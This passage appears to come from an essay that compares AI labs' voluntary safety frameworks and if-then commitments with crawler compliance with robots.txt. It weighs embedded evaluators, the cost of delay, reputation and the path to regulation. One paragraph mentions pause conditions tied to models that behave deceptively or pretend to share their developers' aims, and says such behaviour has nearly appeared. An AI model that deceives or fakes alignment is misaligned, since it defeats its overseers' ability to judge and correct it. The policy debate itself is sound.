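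Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a partial remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether it followed its safety commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Huamani and Chan's (2026) Associated Press article, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

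Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent, arguing that if they sit beside Anthropic's employees, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to, independent auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

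The model implies a different limit. Evaluators working inside a company would make secret breaches riskier, which raises p. They would barely change k, because an evaluator can report that a company broke its framework but has no standing to object when the company replaces it with a weaker one. Embedded evaluators would therefore strengthen a promise most if the company also needed someone else's approval to weaken it.

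### What restraint costs and who can punish a breach

Hiring a scraper to fetch a page costs about two cents or less. Delaying a flagship model is far more expensive. If a company takes in $10 billion a year and a new model would raise that by a tenth, each month of delay loses it about $83 million in revenue, not counting any customers who leave for a rival. Altman acknowledged in September 2026 that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) "have significant costs", though he thought slowing down was worth it.

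The two also differ in when people decide whether to comply. An engineer programs a crawler once to obey robots.txt, and it then skips millions of pages without anyone reconsidering. Following a safety framework requires a company to make a sacrifice only occasionally, and each time the executives know what they are about to give up.

Developers may also care less about the future when their promises matter most. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the old policy's next, much more demanding thresholds within two years. A company that expects the next two years to decide the race places little value on having a good reputation in five years. In the example above, lowering d from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the value of future trust from 90 to 10.

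A newspaper can, on its own, punish a crawler that ignores its robots.txt file by blocking it. The people threatened by a dangerous model have no such option. Someone who has never used an AI product could still catch a disease that an AI model helped create. The people who can punish the developer, such as its customers and investors, may gain from an early release.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, argues that if a lab's internal safety governance fails, no outside mechanism takes over. That is no longer quite true, since the European Commission can now restrict the sale of a model and California has sued OpenAI. If somebody imposed a penalty, it could also hurt a frontier developer more than an obscure scraper, which has much less to lose.

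### A few companies that share the danger

Thousands of organisations run crawlers, and a website owner who catches one may not know whose it is. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and journalists, governments and rivals watch all of them. These companies can also respond to one another quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours.

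Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying it out. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the cooperation it would require between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would set the rules for everyone else.

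A small group also helps only if nearly all its members take part. A publisher can still keep most crawlers out if one in a hundred ignores robots.txt, but if one developer releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, the other developers' restraint doesn't prevent the harm. Karnofsky expected in 2024 that any given AI ability would become cheaper to produce, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them would follow the same rules.

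Companies have a clearer self-interest in keeping AI safety promises than in obeying robots.txt. A company that scrapes a newspaper's articles does little harm to itself, at least until newspapers stop producing useful articles. An AI developer's model might harm its own executives and staff along with everyone else.

But a company's own losses are usually a small part of the harm. Suppose that skipping a safeguard adds a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1 trillion and destroy the company, which is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, of which the company bears $100 million. A purely self-interested company would accept a delay costing up to $100 million to avoid the risk, while the public would want it to accept one costing up to $1 billion.

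The company must also recognise the danger. Amodei has written that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". A developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe has no selfish reason to hold it back. Some employees worry more than their employers do, but they don't necessarily expect their concern to be enough. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief describes a statement in which lab employees, signing as individuals, argued that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI.

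### Whether an if-then commitment can bind its author

Most safety frameworks rely on what Karnofsky and others call if-then commitments, under which a company must have the promised safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold.

Karnofsky argued in 2024 that people could agree on if-then commitments without agreeing about how soon AI would become dangerous. Someone who expects the danger next year expects protections by then, while someone who thinks it will never come expects the company to do little more than run some tests. With such a commitment, testers also have a specific question to answer, and the company knows which protections to start building. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that such policies were concrete enough for labs and governments to adopt, unlike a general call to pause AI.

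Critics doubted that a promise could bind a company that was free to change it. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that you haven't committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The policy had always allowed revisions, and it had an escape clause that, according to GovAI, was later broadened. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

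Many people nonetheless understood the promise as firm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". He says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

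Habryka and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic broke a promise and was right to say so openly. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. These views are consistent, because someone who makes a foolish promise may be right to withdraw it and still owe something to the people who relied on it.

Karnofsky's best argument against strict commitments is that they make it harder to assess models honestly. Under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to pause if it had concluded that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. A crawler has no comparable problem, because robots.txt lists which pages are disallowed.

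This is a good reason not to attach a huge penalty to a company's own verdict. Anthropic responded by removing the penalty, but the argument is at least as good a reason to have someone else give the verdict.

Strict commitments did change Anthropic's behaviour in one area. Karnofsky credits the policy with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work required many busy teams to cooperate, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to delay. He concludes that commitments work best when the goal is "ambitious but achievable". This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from someone who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and it concerns a task the company could do while continuing to release models.

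A promise to stop is a harder test. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow down because of such a policy. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra six months later is evidence against his prediction, but it isn't decisive, because the company's framework was only one of the causes and he hadn't specified how long a slowdown must last to be significant.

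*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions for pausing that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to behave deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since met or nearly met these conditions, and companies have not paused. No company had promised to pause at those points, and it is easy to pick the conditions afterwards. But people get used to things that would once have alarmed them, and so can a company that keeps revising its thresholds.

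### Promises fail when the price rises

This record has three main interpretations. The people who hold them were mostly writing about either AI safety or robots.txt, not comparing the two.

The most pessimistic interpretation is that companies keep promises only while doing so is easy. On this view, decades of obedience to robots.txt showed only that search engines didn't want the disallowed pages. Once AI assistants needed pages to answer questions, OpenAI exempted its fetcher from it. Likewise, Anthropic made its promise to pause when a pause seemed remote, and withdrew it as the hard thresholds approached. If so, a company's record of keeping easy promises is almost no evidence that it will keep a difficult one.

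Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but expects his proposals to be "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues more generally that when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, who never gave Anthropic's policy any credence and asked others to stop being surprised in the same direction.

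The view explains the rewritten frameworks well, but it is worse at explaining OpenAI's slowdown and the training crawlers that still obeyed robots.txt when researchers tested them. It becomes impossible to disprove if pessimists respond to every kept promise by concluding afterwards that the company must have given up little. Mowshowitz avoids this problem. He wrote in April 2026 that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something important by doing so, he will have been wrong and will say so publicly.

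### Companies with names to protect mostly behave

A more hopeful view is that crawler operators ignored robots.txt mainly because they were anonymous. GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed the file on researchers' test sites, while almost none of the little-known crawlers behind custom ChatGPT apps did. Every frontier AI developer has a reputation to protect, so it should keep its safety promises more reliably than the average crawler obeys robots.txt.

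In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that reputation is a stronger force than people think, though he doesn't claim that companies always keep their promises. He describes how he has tried to use it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

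Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, tended to score well on the White House promises, which fits this view. But as with the early signatories, the pledge may simply have suited what they were already doing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes Amodei's recruiting method but warns that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever they think it values, so its rivals may misjudge what recruits care about. He also thinks that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that goes against its own interests.

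Reputation also depends on what people notice. ByteDance is well known, but its crawler still ignored robots.txt. OpenAI's exemption for ChatGPT-User drew criticism mainly in the search-marketing press. A company probably has more to lose by releasing an obviously dangerous model than by quietly doing fewer tests, so reputation should best protect the visible parts of a safety framework.

### Voluntary rules prepare the way for law

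Other people see voluntary rules as a temporary stage in which companies and governments find out what works before the law makes it compulsory. If they are right, it would be a mistake to judge robots.txt or a safety framework only by how well companies follow it during that stage.

Hingle and Knodel (2025), in *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment*, take this position on web crawling. They want clear signals first, and want engineers to work with policymakers to eventually give those signals legal backing. Kahle expected much the same sequence and opposed it.

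Karnofsky held this view of AI safety in 2024. He wrote that no one should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that regulators should eventually be stricter than companies would be with themselves. Hubinger has said that his case for these policies always depended on their becoming regulation. During the 2026 debate he called that "extremely unlikely" and advised people to put less weight on the idea.

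Amodei describes a similar path in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic first supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, because nobody yet knew enough to write more specific rules. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for a system like aircraft regulation. Outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers, and the government could block a model that failed.

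The history supports much of this. GovAI considers the companies' frameworks a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. In 2024, Karnofsky guessed that commitments might be ready for formal standards in about two years, and California passed its law one year later.

But these laws copied the form of the frameworks much more than their hardest promises. California requires a company to have a framework and follow it, but doesn't specify when the company must stop. Like CSIS, Karnofsky found that lawmakers are much more willing to require what companies already do than what no company has tried.

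Governments could avoid depending on companies' existing practice by writing the conditions themselves. The newsletter Transformer describes a proposal for a policy blueprint that would set out in advance how a government might respond to particular AI abilities or harms. Companies would then face rules written by someone else, as crawlers do with robots.txt, but a regulator would enforce them.
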